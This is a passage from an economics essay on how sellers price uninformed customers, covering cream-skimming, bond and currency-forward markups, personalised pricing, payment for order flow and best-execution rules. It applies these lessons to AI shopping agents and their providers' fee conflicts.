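In the earlier example, Glosten and Milgrom's market maker couldn't tell its customers apart. With 20 informed customers in every 100, it sold a share worth $100 on average at $102 and bought it at $98. Now suppose that 50 of the 80 uninformed customers are small investors, and that a trading firm can recognise their orders. Because none of these 50 is informed, the firm could trade with them at $100 and still break even. If it takes their orders, 20 of the 50 customers left on the exchange are informed, which is 40% instead of 20%. The market makers there then have to sell at $104 and buy at $96.

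| Average result per customer | All customers together | Small investors separated, firms compete for them | Small investors separated, firm matches the exchange's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 small investors | −$2 | $0 | −$4 |
| 30 other uninformed customers | −$2 | −$4 | −$4 |
| 20 informed customers | +$8 | +$6 | +$6 |
| Trading firm's total profit | – | $0 | $200 |

Economists call this cream-skimming. The firm takes the customers who are cheapest to serve and leaves the others in a market where the average customer is riskier to trade with. The 30 other uninformed customers, who might be pension funds that need cash for payouts, have not changed, but they lose twice as much as before.

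The small investors gain only if firms compete for their orders. The exchange's price rose to $104 because these investors left, and a firm that only has to match that price can charge them $104 and keep the $200 or share it with the brokers who send the orders.

Sorting customers this way requires a sign of ignorance that is hard to fake, because an informed trader would gladly pose as a small investor. Battalio and Holden (2001) identify characteristics of a trader or an order that an outsider can easily verify, such as whether the customer trades professionally. They cite a 1991 industry report which confirmed that firms buying order flow normally excluded professional traders' orders.

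Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara (1996), in *Cream-Skimming or Profit-Sharing?*, tested whether such arrangements separated informed from uninformed orders. They chose shares that were known to be part of these arrangements and that traded both in New York and on the smaller Cincinnati exchange. From the pattern of trades, they estimated what proportion of the trading on each exchange came from people with private information. The proportion differed significantly between the two exchanges, in the direction that cream-skimming would predict.

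### Small customers pay more for bonds

Uninformed customers do not always get better prices. Small investors did badly in American municipal bonds, which cities, states and other local bodies issue to borrow money. These bonds had no central exchange, so anyone who wanted to sell had to ask dealers for quotes one by one. Green, Hollifield and Schürhoff (2007), in *Financial Intermediation and the Costs of Trading in an Opaque Market*, found that dealers earned lower percentage markups on larger trades, even though they were more likely to lose money on those trades.

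The same study's 2004 working paper covers trades from May 2000 to July 2001 and matches about 909,000 dealers' purchases from customers with the later sales of the same bonds. Dealers' average markup was 3.1% on trades of up to $5,000 and 0.075% on trades above $5 million. They lost money on 0.7% of the smallest trades and 18.3% of the largest.

Part of this gap could be the cost of handling an order, since 3.1% of $5,000 is only $155. But a fixed cost can't explain why the median profit rose from $148 on the smallest trades to $2,281 on trades of $500,000 to $750,000, then fell to zero on trades above $2.5 million. A customer selling $5 million of bonds is probably an institution that knows the market and brings the dealer regular business.

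To separate costs from bargaining power, Green and colleagues modelled each purchase as a division of surplus. The seller has a reservation price *v*, and the dealer expects to clear an amount *R* from reselling the bond, after costs. If the dealer's bargaining power is *b*, between 0 and 1, the price is

*bv* + (1 − *b*)*R*.

The seller gets everything the bond will bring in when *b* is 0 and only the reservation price when *b* is 1. The observed markup is then the sum of the dealer's cost, luck in reselling and the dealer's share of the surplus. Luck can raise or lower a markup, but the dealer's share can only raise it, so the lopsidedness of markups indicates how large that share is. For a typical bond that a dealer bought and resold in one piece on the same day, the model's estimates were about 0.02% for the cost and about 1.2% for the gain from bargaining power. Unrecorded differences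 in cost between trades could also make markups lopsided, so the true share may be smaller.

### What one more dealer is worth

The bond records didn't identify customers, so trade size had to stand in for a customer's knowledge, but currency records contain more detail. A European exporter that expects a payment in dollars can use a currency forward, a contract that fixes the exchange rate today for a swap at a later date. Hau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017), in *Discriminatory pricing of over-the-counter derivatives*, used regulators' data on 556,297 euro–dollar forwards that 10,062 non-financial firms traded with 204 dealers between April 2016 and March 2017. They compared each contract's rate with the midpoint of dealers' quotes at the same moment and measured the difference in pips. A pip is a hundredth of a cent per euro, or $100 on a contract for €1 million.

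After adjusting for the contract, the dealer and market conditions, the study found that the firm a quarter of the way up the ranking paid 2.5 pips, the middle firm 12.1 and the firm three-quarters of the way up 30.1. On €1 million, those prices come to $250, $1,210 and $3,010 for the same service.

Firms that dealt with more banks paid much less. The 68% of firms that used a single dealer paid 17.5 pips on average, those with four dealers paid 5, and those with five or more paid around 2. Firms also paid more if they traded less or had little experience with other derivatives. Together, these measures of sophistication explained only a fifth of the differences in what firms paid, though Hau and colleagues consider that a minimum because the measures are imperfect. They found no sign that dealers charged for the risk of a firm going bankrupt. Firms tended to get slightly worse rates from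 banks that also lent them money. The published version of the study estimates that the median firm paid 10.9 pips more than blue-chip companies because it was less sophisticated.

Dealers also profited from knowing the current price. In contracts negotiated with a single dealer, the dealer was slow to update its price when the market moved, and slower when the delay was profitable for the dealer. When the market moved one pip in the firm's favour in the 30 seconds before the trade, the firm's cost relative to the midpoint rose by about 0.58 pips, because the dealer didn't pass on the whole improvement. When the market moved one pip against the firm, its cost fell by only 0.26 pips.

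Nearly all of this disappeared when a firm used an electronic platform that sends a request for a quote to several dealers at once. A firm of average sophistication paid about 13 pips less on such a platform, and less sophisticated firms no longer paid more than others. The platform protected weak firms by making it likely that a rival dealer was quoting too, not by hiding them, since dealers could still see who was asking.

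Firms that only ever traded with one dealer also got better rates on the platforms. Hau and colleagues explain that a dealer can't see how many others have received the request, so even a firm that asks one dealer benefits from the possibility that it asked five. Only 12% of the firms used a platform, and those that chose to may have been shrewder in ways the data don't capture. That would exaggerate the benefit, but it would not easily explain why, among platform users, unsophisticated firms got rates as good as sophisticated ones did.

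An agent can ask five sellers for a quote with almost no effort from the user, which removes one reason small customers ask only one seller. The quotes help less when the goods differ, as used bicycles do.

### What garages quote to callers who sound lost

Records of past trades can't fully separate the effect of a customer's ignorance from that of other things that go with it, such as being small. *Repairing the Damage* (Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer, 2017) dealt with this by controlling what customers said. Callers asked car-repair shops for quotes and seemed either to know the usual price, to have a wrong price in mind, or to have no idea. Callers who mentioned a higher benchmark price got higher quotes. Women got higher quotes than men when callers showed that they had no idea of the price, but this difference disappeared when callers named a benchmark.

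A repair costs a garage the same whoever owns the car, so the garage has no reason to fear a well-informed caller as a market maker fears an informed trader. An uninformed caller therefore doesn't save the garage any money that it could pass on as a lower price, and the garage can use the caller's ignorance only to judge how much it can charge.

The garages couldn't observe how much a caller knew, and they may have used the caller's sex as a clue until they had a better one. The name of the model behind an agent could become a similar clue. A seller's agent might quote more to any buyer whose agent runs on a cheap model, even a buyer who knows the market well. Naming a benchmark price is an easy defence, since even a weak agent can look one up. But the price has to be right, because an agent that relies on an old or invented one may do worse than an agent that names no price, as the callers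 who named the high benchmark did.

Garages in the study were more likely to lower the price when a woman asked than when a man did. Weaker customers can therefore end up paying less than the initial quote if they, or their agents, ask for a reduction.

### Prices fitted to each customer

A seller that knows enough about its customers can tailor prices to them without waiting for them to sound uninformed. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) studied this with ZipRecruiter, a website where businesses advertise jobs. The company charged small businesses $99 a month. In the first experiment, it quoted new customers random prices, and Dubé and Misra used the results to estimate how much each kind of business would pay. They used 133 features from the registration form, including the state, type of job and benefits on offer.

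In a second experiment in autumn 2015, the company quoted some small businesses $99, some $249 and some a personal price of up to $499.

| Price quoted | Share who signed up | Revenue per business quoted |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personal price | 15% | $41.59 |

Personal prices brought in more than the flat $249, but a difference that large could be due to chance. The results closely matched the first experiment's predictions, which makes the estimates of customers' gains and losses more credible.

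Dubé and Misra compared personal prices with the single price that would have earned the company the most, $327. With no cap on personal prices, 63% of businesses would have received a lower price. But their average gain from the service, after paying for it, would have fallen by 25%, from about $95 to $71, because those who paid more lost much more than the others gained. The company's profit would have risen by 19%. With the $499 cap, customers' average gain fell by only 2%, and the company still earned over 8% more. (None of the businesses in the experiment paid less than the original $99.)

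The businesses that got lower prices tended to be smaller, typically with 10 employees rather than 20. They benefited when the seller recognised that they wouldn't pay much. Not knowing the going rate is a different weakness, and it hurts buyers when the seller recognises it. A small business with a good agent might be unable to pay much but still know the going rate. A rich buyer with a poor agent would be in the worst position.

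Hiding some information from the seller doesn't necessarily help customers. Dubé and Misra simulated what would happen if the company could use only some of the six groups of features. Customers as a whole always did worse than with the best single price, and in several cases they did even worse than when the company used all six groups. In the concert-ticket example, by contrast, buyers as a group gained when the seller could roughly guess how much each of them valued a ticket.

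ZipRecruiter didn't publish its prices, and a business had to register to get a quote. Dubé and Misra thought this would make it hard for software to discover which registration answers led to a lower price. They also expected businesses to answer truthfully because the website used the answers to find suitable job candidates. An AI agent could fill in a form many times with different answers. Personal pricing may therefore be harder to sustain when customers have agents, at least where false answers don't make the service worse for them.

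Shoppers can also face different prices without any sign that the seller has judged them individually. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 volunteers in four American cities simultaneously added the same groceries from the same shop to their baskets on the delivery service Instacart. Prices differed between shoppers for 74% of the items. In one Seattle shop, a box of crackers cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.89, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025).

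Instacart told CBS (2025) that these tests weren't dynamic pricing, because prices never changed in real time, and that retailers had long tested prices in their physical shops. It ended the programme on 22 December 2025. According to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the tests were meant to show retailers what customers would pay. A shopper could see the higher price by chance, so the price differences alone don't show that Instacart charged weaker customers more.

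A shopper who sees only one price can't detect such a test, but a company that supplies agents to thousands of shoppers could compare the prices they see. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* mentions a proposed federal law against certain kinds of individualised pricing. The details of such a law would matter because, judging by ZipRecruiter's customers, most of a company's customers could pay more if it responded to a ban by charging everyone the most profitable single price.

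### When weakness lowers the price

These cases are consistent if a seller's price has three parts: the cost of the goods, an allowance for what the customer may know, and a margin that depends on what the customer will accept. A seller who recognises an uninformed customer can reduce the allowance but may raise the margin. In the share example, if the seller drops the $2 allowance but adds a $3 margin because the customer won't check other prices, the customer is $1 worse off.

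The allowance exists only when the goods have a common value that the customer might know better than the seller, and the margin lasts only if rivals can't easily undercut it.

| | Several sellers compete | The customer deals with one seller |
|---|---|---|
| Customer might know more about the common value | Better price, as for small investors when firms compete for their orders | Better or worse, depending on whether the allowance or the margin changes more |
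| Customer can't know more than the seller | Little effect, as for forwards on quote platforms | Worse price, as for forwards from one dealer and car repairs |

An ignorant customer has no such advantage when the item has a common value that the seller knows and the customer doesn't. The currency dealers knew the latest price, and their customers often didn't. Similarly, if a bicycle buyer's agent admits that it can't judge a frame from photographs, the owner has a reason not to mention a crack in it.

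Most deals that people now give to agents, such as bargaining down a subscription, belong in the bottom right of the table. In these deals, a weak agent should avoid being recognised as weaker, or its user should find another seller.

### What an agent should disclose

Selling used goods is the main exception, because the owner may know more about the goods than the buyer does. In the earlier phone example, half of the phones were worth $110 and half were worth $90. The refurbisher could pay only $98 because 20 of the 60 owners had strong agents that could tell which kind they were selling.

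If all 40 weak agents could prove that they knew nothing about the battery, competing refurbishers would offer them $100. The price for everyone else would fall to $90, because the only other phones on sale would be the bad ones. If only 20 weak agents could prove it, those 20 would get $100 and the refurbishers would offer everyone else about $96.67. The other 20 owners with weak agents would get $1.33 less than if nobody had disclosed anything. They are in the same position as the uninformed customers left behind on the stock exchange.

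Proving ignorance is harder for an agent than for a small investor. A provider could accurately certify which model is running, but the refurbisher would still lose if the phone's owner had a strong model study the battery records first and then sent a weak one to sell the phone. Disclosing the battery records would be more useful, because the refurbisher could then judge the phone and the agent's ability to read them would no longer matter.

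Hiding which model it runs on may not protect a weak agent for long. In private haggling, a strong agent might gain by proving its strength, because its counterparty would then waste less time on bluffs and low offers. If most strong agents did so, counterparties would assume that any silent agent was weak. Weak agents could avoid this only if the marketplace hid every agent's model, and even then a counterparty might guess the model from how an agent writes.

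Disclosing a budget usually hurts the buyer, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because the seller learns how much margin the buyer will tolerate. But a visible ceiling that the agent can't exceed may work as a commitment, as the $45 payment account did in the bicycle example. A buyer who can prove that they can't afford the normal price may also get a discount, as ZipRecruiter's smaller customers did, if the seller would otherwise lose the sale.

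Whether an agent should disclose its instructions depends on what sellers would learn from them. If the instruction is "find a bicycle before Monday", they learn that the buyer is in a hurry. Disclosing "get several quotes and take the lowest" can help even an agent that negotiates poorly, because each seller learns that it has rivals and there is little left to negotiate. This works only if sellers believe it, and any agent can claim to have other offers. A marketplace could help by letting every buyer send a request to several sellers at once without showing the sellers how many received it, as the currency platforms do.

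An experiment with phones could test these predictions. Agents for the owners would sell to refurbishers' agents under conditions that differed in three ways:

- The phones would be either used, with battery records that only some owners' agents could interpret, or new and sealed, so that only the owners' reservation prices were private.
- Each owner would deal with either one refurbisher or three competing ones.
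- The refurbishers' agents would be told that the owner's agent was weak, told that it was strong, or told nothing.

Researchers would assign the descriptions at random, so some would be false. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an owner got a low price because the refurbisher believed the agent was weak or because the agent haggled badly. With roughly 400 deals for each of the 12 conditions, the experiment would need about 4,800 deals, half as many negotiations as Liang and Xu ran.

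Calling an agent weak should raise offers for used phones when three refurbishers compete, lower them for new phones when there is only one refurbisher, and make little difference for new phones when there are three. The case of used phones and a single refurbisher is the hardest to predict and the closest to an ordinary second-hand sale. If calling the agent weak lowered offers there too, the refurbishers' agents would be using the label mainly to find easy targets, and a marketplace would have good reason to hide which model each side was using.

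## Rules on selling customers' orders

Trading firms pay brokers to send them small investors' orders, because these investors rarely know anything about a share that the firm doesn't. This practice, called payment for order flow, resembles the fee that an AI agent's provider might earn from sellers. In both cases, the customer gives the instructions, but a company on the other side of the deal pays the intermediary. The United States permits these payments and requires brokers to disclose them, while Britain and the European Union have banned them.

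### How one order pays three parties

Suppose an investor uses a broker's app to buy 100 shares. The best prices on the exchanges are $10.00 for sellers and $10.04 for buyers, and the shares are worth $10.02 each on average. On an exchange she would pay $1,004, which is $2 more than the shares are worth.

The broker sends her order to a trading firm instead, and the firm sells her the shares at $10.03. She saves $1 of the $2 she would have paid on the exchange, and this saving is called price improvement. The firm pays the broker 20 cents for the order. Filling it costs the firm 50 cents on average, including occasional losses to customers who did know something, so the firm keeps the remaining 30 cents.

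Whether the 20 cents hurts her depends on where it comes from. If the firm would have charged $10.03 anyway, the payment comes out of its profit. But if competition has already reduced that profit to zero, the investor and the broker have only $1.50 to share, and each extra cent for the broker reduces her price improvement by a cent. She may get the money back through a lower commission. The table assumes that each order costs the broker 80 cents to handle.

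| Arrangement | Price improvement | Firm pays broker | Commission | Investor's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | $1.50 | $0 | $0.80 | $1.30 |
| Broker passes on the whole payment | $0.70 | $0.80 | $0 | $1.30 |
| Broker keeps part of the payment | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0 | $1.70 |

In the last case the investor loses 40 cents and has no way to notice. Her app shows zero commission and a price better than the exchange's. Even that comparison may make the broker look better than it should, because the exchange's spread might be narrower if small investors' orders went there.

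Payments to brokers can also influence which firm gets the order. Suppose one firm offers the investor $1.00 of price improvement and the broker 20 cents, while a rival offers the investor 60 cents and the broker 50 cents. The rival's offer is worth less in total, but if the broker takes it, the broker earns 30 cents more and the investor gets 40 cents less. If every firm paid brokers the same amount per order, the broker would have no reason to pick the one with the worse price.

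### Telling customers about the payment

American brokers must tell each customer their policy on these payments, and the total they received over the past year, when the account opens and once a year afterwards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, estimates that 3,342 firms send these disclosures to about 330 million accounts. According to the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2026), each firm spends about 78 hours a year on them, or less than three seconds per account. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS* explains that brokers must also publish quarterly reports describing the terms of their payment arrangements.

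The investor can't tell from an annual total which row of the table she is in. She would need to know what other firms would have charged for the same order at the same moment. The reports can also be vague. *Disclosure of Routing Information*, published by FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, lists faults such as writing that a firm "may" receive payment, or leaving out the prices in arrangements where the rate depends on volume.

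Disclosure might work better for people with AI agents, since an agent could compare hundreds of brokers' reports in minutes. That would help only if the agent's provider doesn't receive similar payments.

### What happened where regulators banned it

Britain's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, banned the payments in 2012 after concluding that they conflicted with brokers' duties to their customers. In a later study, the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, found that the share of small investors' trades in Britain that went through at the best quoted price rose from 65% in 2010 to more than 90% in 2014. The timing fits the ban, but the study had no comparison group, so other changes may have caused some of the improvement.

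In 2022 the Dutch and Spanish regulators compared the prices customers got at places that paid for orders with the prices available elsewhere at the same moment. Both found that customers usually got worse prices where the broker received a payment. This method is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, but it leaves out commissions. If avoiding a €5 commission means getting a price that is 0.1% worse, someone buying €200 of shares still saves money, because the worse price costs them only 20 cents, but someone buying €20,000 of shares loses €20 on the price, which is more than the commission they avoided.

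The American evidence is more favorable to the practice, at least for shares. In *Payment for Order Flow and Asset Choice*, the economists Thomas Ernst and Chester Spatt found that brokers received little for share orders and that customers generally got better prices than the exchanges were quoting. Brokers received much more for orders in options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. A broker therefore has a reason to encourage customers to trade options instead of shares. Customers who would have been better off with shares lose if they follow that encouragement, even if they get a good price on the option.

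The EU's ban took effect on 28 March 2024. The text published by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, forbids firms to accept any fee, commission or other benefit from a third party for sending clients' orders to a particular place. This applies to orders from small investors and from clients who have asked to be treated as professionals. Countries where brokers already took such payments could exempt them until 30 June 2026, for customers in the same country. Germany did so. The ban has applied there in full since 1 July 2026, according to *PFOF is gone, the conflict of interest isn't* (2026), an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman.

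European lawmakers decided that disclosure could not resolve the conflict of interest, which begins when a broker chooses which trading firms to connect to. A German broker may not accept payment for orders even if it passes on every cent to the customer. The ban covers both the second and third arrangements in the table, although only the third costs the investor extra. The advantage is that nobody has to work out which of the two a broker is using.

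Trade Republic, a large German broker, prepared early for the ban. Heise online's *Trade Republic receives license for its own trading venue* (2026) reports that the German regulator, BaFin, licensed one of the broker's subsidiaries to run a trading venue in January 2026. In July, Trade Republic (2026) announced that it would fill orders at the best price among all relevant exchanges. ntv's *Trade Republic baut nach EU-Verbot sein Angebot um* (2026) describes this as a fundamental change of system in response to the ban. The trading firm Lang & Schwarz then issued a profit warning, according to *Lang & Schwarz* (2026). The firm had evidently earned a good deal from Trade Republic's orders. It is not yet clear how much of the lost profit will reach investors as better prices and how much will go to Trade Republic or other trading firms.

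### The same payment under another name

On 22 July, three weeks after the exemption ended, BaFin published a notice on how it would apply the ban. *Germany's PFOF ban is now fully in force* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026) calls the notice unusually concrete. BaFin looks at where money comes from and what it pays for, whatever the contract calls the payment. It named three arrangements it won't accept, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI shopping.

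| What BaFin rejects | What an agent's provider might do |
|---|---|
| The trading firm credits the customer's account, and the money then goes to the broker, which lowers its fee | A seller pays "cashback" to the user, and the provider collects it as part of the subscription |
| The broker passes orders to another firm, which collects the payment | A checkout company places the order and collects the seller's fee |
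| The broker's group owns the trading venue, which charges inflated fees and returns them as profit | The provider's parent company runs the marketplace and overcharges sellers |

A rule for AI agents that covered only payments made directly to the provider would miss all three.

BaFin does allow a broker to fill customers' orders from its own holdings, because the broker then takes the risk that prices will move. A&O Shearman point out that this moves the conflict of interest from choosing a trading firm to setting the price. A company that provides shopping agents would have the same conflict if it sold goods to its own users. If the company behind the bicycle buyer's agent also sold used bicycles, it would not need a commission from an outsider, but it would gain every dollar that the buyer overpaid. A ban on commissions alone could encourage providers to become sellers.

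Banning payments for customers' orders can also raise what customers pay. German brokers could offer trades without commission because trading firms covered the cost, and some have since raised their charges. Smaller brokers may struggle to afford the alternatives that BaFin allows. If a similar rule stopped sellers from paying for AI agents, providers would probably charge users more. Someone who buys one used bicycle a year would do better with an agent that is free to use but adds a dollar or two to the price than with a subscription of $20 a month.

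### Auctioning every order

In December 2022 the SEC proposed making trading firms compete for each small investor's order. A firm that wanted to sell shares to an investor at $10.03 would first have had to put her order into an open auction at that price, where a rival could offer to sell at $10.02. The broker could still have received a payment, but the payment would have had less influence on the price.

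*Would Order-by-Order Auctions Be Competitive?*, by Ernst, Spatt and Jian Sun, models auctions for individual orders. In the model, auctions are better at giving each order to the firm that can fill it most cheaply, but investors can still get worse prices, particularly in shares that are hard to trade. At present a broker can judge each trading firm on its average performance over thousands of orders, so a firm has to offer decent prices on difficult orders as well as easy ones. In an auction for a single order, the firm that most misjudges the share's value tends to win, so firms bid cautiously.

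The objection is weaker for many purchases made through agents. If an agent asks five shops to bid to sell a new pair of headphones, each shop knows what it pays for them, so winning gives it no reason to think it misjudged the deal. Selling a used phone is more like the share auction, unless the agent gives every refurbisher the battery records.

The American auctions never began because the SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with a separate one on best execution. *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) states that the SEC does not intend to adopt either proposal and that any future rule would need a new one.

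A year later the SEC proposed removing another protection, the trade-through rule. It requires trading firms and exchanges to have procedures to prevent trades at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. The firm in the example generally can't charge $10.05 while an exchange offers the shares at $10.04. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) argues that markets are now so fast and well connected that brokers' duty of best execution no longer needs the rule's support. The SEC took comments until 17 August. If it adopts the proposal, American investors whose brokers accept payments will depend more heavily on the duty of best execution.

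### Who pays the shopping assistant

Sellers can pay an assistant's provider a merchant fee, a share of each sale completed inside the assistant. They can pay a referral commission when the assistant sends a user to their own site and the user buys something there. Or they can pay for placement, a prominent position they are charged for whether or not anyone buys.

When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that sellers would pay a small fee on each completed sale and that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT recommended. But if several sellers offered the same product, ChatGPT could take into account whether a seller had enabled purchases inside the assistant, along with price, availability and quality. This would be like a stockbroker that gives neutral advice on which share to buy but, when choosing a trading firm to fill the order, may favour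 firms that pay it. In January 2026 OpenAI also said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, labelled and kept separate from the answers.

A fee can distort an agent's choices even when every seller pays the same rate. Suppose the fee is 4% and two bicycles would suit the buyer equally well, one at $50 and the other at $80. The provider earns $2.00 on the cheaper bicycle, $3.20 on the more expensive one, and nothing if the agent advises the buyer to repair his old one. A flat fee per sale would remove the reason to favor the more expensive bicycle, but the provider would still earn money only if the buyer bought one.

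Investors usually tell their broker which share they want, so order-flow rules mainly govern where the broker sends the order. Shoppers often leave more to their agent. Someone who asks for "a decent bicycle for getting to work" lets the agent choose the product, the seller and perhaps the price, and a payment could affect all three. The options trades that Ernst and Spatt studied are therefore a better guide to shopping agents than share trades. A rule copied from the EU's would need to cover payments from manufacturers for recommending their brands, as well as payments from shops for sending them customers.

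Regulators could borrow the Dutch and Spanish method to check for harm. They could send the same request at the same moment through agents with and without seller-paid fees, then compare the total price, including delivery and any charge for the agent. Both agents would have to run on the same model for the comparison to isolate the effect of the fees. The method would work well for new goods at posted prices but poorly for used ones.

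### Agents distrust the label, not the payment

AI agents seem less likely to choose products labeled as sponsored. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where an agent had to choose one of eight products, shown in two rows of four. They ran 500 versions of the page for each kind of product, shuffling the positions, varying the prices and ratings, and attaching labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Assigning the labels randomly let them separate a label's effect from the product's own appeal.

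Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all less likely to choose a product if it carried the "Sponsored" label and more likely to choose one that the shop endorsed. All three favoured the top row, though they preferred different columns. (Position mattered much less in Microsoft's simulated marketplace, perhaps because the agents in the mock shop worked from a picture of the page.)

Allouah and colleagues estimated these effects with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score and makes an agent's chance of choosing it proportional to *e* raised to that score. If being in the top row adds *a* to the score, and price lowers it by *b* times the logarithm of the price, then a product in the bottom row can match an otherwise identical one above it only by multiplying its price by

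*e*^(−*a*/*b*).

Suppose *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 2. A seller with an $80 bicycle in the bottom row would have to cut its price to about $56 for agents to choose it as often as the same bicycle at $80 in the top row. The less an agent responds to price, the smaller *b* is and the more a seller will pay for a good position. Allouah and colleagues found that agents responded to price, though perhaps less than one would expect.

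The agents' bias against sponsored products protects users only when the shop labels them honestly. If a shop sold unlabelled places in the top row, or sold its "Overall Pick" endorsement, the agents' preferences would favour the advertiser. A fee that goes to the agent's provider doesn't appear on the page. As more purchases go through agents, sellers may move their money from labelled advertisements, which now count against them, to payments that agents can't see. A labelling rule would then cover less and less of the problem, which is an argument for restricting the payments themselves.

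### An unpaid agent can still overpay

Many of the agents' mistakes in the mock shop had nothing to do with money from sellers. In one test, all eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper, and the agent wasn't told to put price first. When the discount was only 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose the cheaper listing more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. Errors were less common with newer models and larger discounts, but even GPT-4.1 failed more than 9% of the time in one of the price tests. Sometimes the agent couldn't tell the listings apart, and sometimes it noticed the lower price but dismissed it as a display error or a temporary discount.

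Sellers also won customers without paying anyone, so a ban on payments would not have applied. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agents, with instructions not to invent features. In three-quarters of cases the rewrite made no clear difference to sales, but in the rest a single attempt greatly increased the product's market share.

In Project Deal, a buyer with the stronger model paid about $2.45 less for an item that would otherwise cost around $20. A 4% merchant fee on the same item is 80 cents. Roughly, then, a user who switched from a strong agent funded by sellers to a weak one that took no fees would lose $2.45 and save at most 80 cents, if the seller had been adding the whole fee to the price. But if the fee leads the agent to steer its user to the $80 bicycle when the $50 one would have done just as well, the user loses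 $30. A ban or a duty of loyalty could prevent this kind of loss.

But no rule on payments helps the bicycle buyer whose loyal but weak agent pays $75 instead of $45. The extra $30 goes to the bicycle's owner, who was entitled to ask for it. A regulator could object only by showing that $75 was a bad price, and no exchange publishes a quote for that bicycle to compare it with.

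## Whether a best-execution duty can work without a public price

Stockbrokers owe their customers a duty of best execution, which means seeking the most favourable terms reasonably available. A broker who gets a customer a bad price can break the law even if nobody paid the broker to do it. A similar duty on the providers of AI agents might help the buyer of the $75 bicycle, if regulators could enforce it without the public quotes they use to check brokers' prices.

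### What a broker has to do

The duty of best execution is older than America's federal securities laws. The SEC traces it to an implied promise that brokers make to every customer. FINRA's Rule 5310 requires brokers to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a share, so that the customer gets as favourable a price as conditions allow. How much diligence is reasonable depends on the size of the order, the cost of trading in each market and the price information available.

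Whether a broker has followed the rule depends mainly on how it searched for a price. A broker that compares the available prices and misses a better one by a second has not broken the rule. Instead of examining every order, brokers can carry out a "regular and rigorous review", at least once a quarter, of the prices their customers got and the prices other trading firms or exchanges would have given them. If another firm or exchange keeps offering better prices, the broker must send orders there or justify not doing so.

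Article 27 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms to take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result for a client. For small investors, that result is measured by the total of the price and all the costs of the trade. The firm must write down how it chooses where to trade, check whether its method works, and show clients who ask that it followed it.

Detailed EU rules also cover products that don't trade on an exchange. The firm has to check that the price is fair by gathering market data and, where possible, comparing similar products. An agent buying a bicycle could do the same. If it had looked up three comparable sales at $42, $48 and $55 before it bargained, it would have had a reason to refuse $75. A reviewer could tell from its log whether it had looked.

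### How a public quote makes the duty checkable

Suppose three exchanges offer a share at $10.04, $10.05 and $10.07. A public data feed combines their quotes and shows $10.04 as the best price for buyers. If a broker buys 100 shares for a customer at $10.05 at that moment, the customer pays $1 more than necessary. A computer can run this check on millions of orders without knowing anything about the customer or the company. Markets Media quotes Max Resnick, who wants fewer trading rules, as saying that brokers' performance is "extremely easy to audit" for this reason.

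The trade-through rule, also called the order protection rule or Rule 611, makes the best quote nearly a minimum standard, although it has exceptions and doesn't protect quotes for very small numbers of shares. The SEC adopted the rule in 2005 partly as a backstop for best execution, because investors had difficulty checking the prices they received.

The rule was still in force in early December 2026, but the SEC may soon repeal it. Gayed (2026) reports in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* that the SEC has received about 1,200 comments on its proposal. Jamie Selway, the head of its trading division, expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

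After repeal, the data feed would still provide the public quote, but a broker could accept a worse price if it could justify doing so under the duty of best execution. The SEC argues that competition would keep such cases rare. It examined trades to which the rule doesn't apply and found that, in the second quarter of 2025, no more than 2.4% of trades in very small lots or outside normal hours took place at a worse price than the best quote.

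Another SEC comparison, of trades in high-priced shares, is less reassuring. Someone may quote a better price for a few of these shares than the official best quote. Trades on exchanges missed the better price 1% to 5% of the time. Trading firms fill most small investors' orders off the exchanges, where trades of more than one share missed it 11% to 19% of the time.

The trading firm Citadel Securities wants to keep the trade-through rule. *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* (Chmiel, 2026) reports the firm's argument that repeal could move small investors' orders away from exchanges and weaken the quotes displayed there. Those quotes would then be a less reliable benchmark for best execution. Selway has called the best public quote "a consistent baseline for best execution", in remarks cited in SIFMA's *The Trade-Through Rule and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS*. SIFMA,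 which represents brokers and asset managers, supports the SEC's aim of making the market less complex, but it warned that brokers might keep paying for every exchange's data while losing the backstop.

FINRA is already reconsidering what the duty should require. In a July 2026 notice, it asked whether the best public quote will still be an important benchmark after the trade-through rule is repealed, according to WilmerHale's *FINRA Requests Industry Input on the Future of Best Execution* (2026). It also asked how brokers use AI to handle orders, and whether brokers that follow a documented review method should automatically count as complying. The notice proposes no change to the text of Rule 5310, as Sidley's *"FINRA Forward" Turns its Focus to Best Execution* (2026) points out. In a comment letter, the Georgetown finance professor James Angel wrote that the end of the trade-through rule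 would make Rule 5310 "even more important".

### Large differences between brokers

Even with a public quote, the duty has left large differences in what customers pay. For *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* (2022), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues sent identical orders at the same moment through six accounts at five American brokers, about 85,000 orders in all. Buying and then selling a share cost 0.07% on average in the cheapest account and 0.46% in the most expensive, before any commission.

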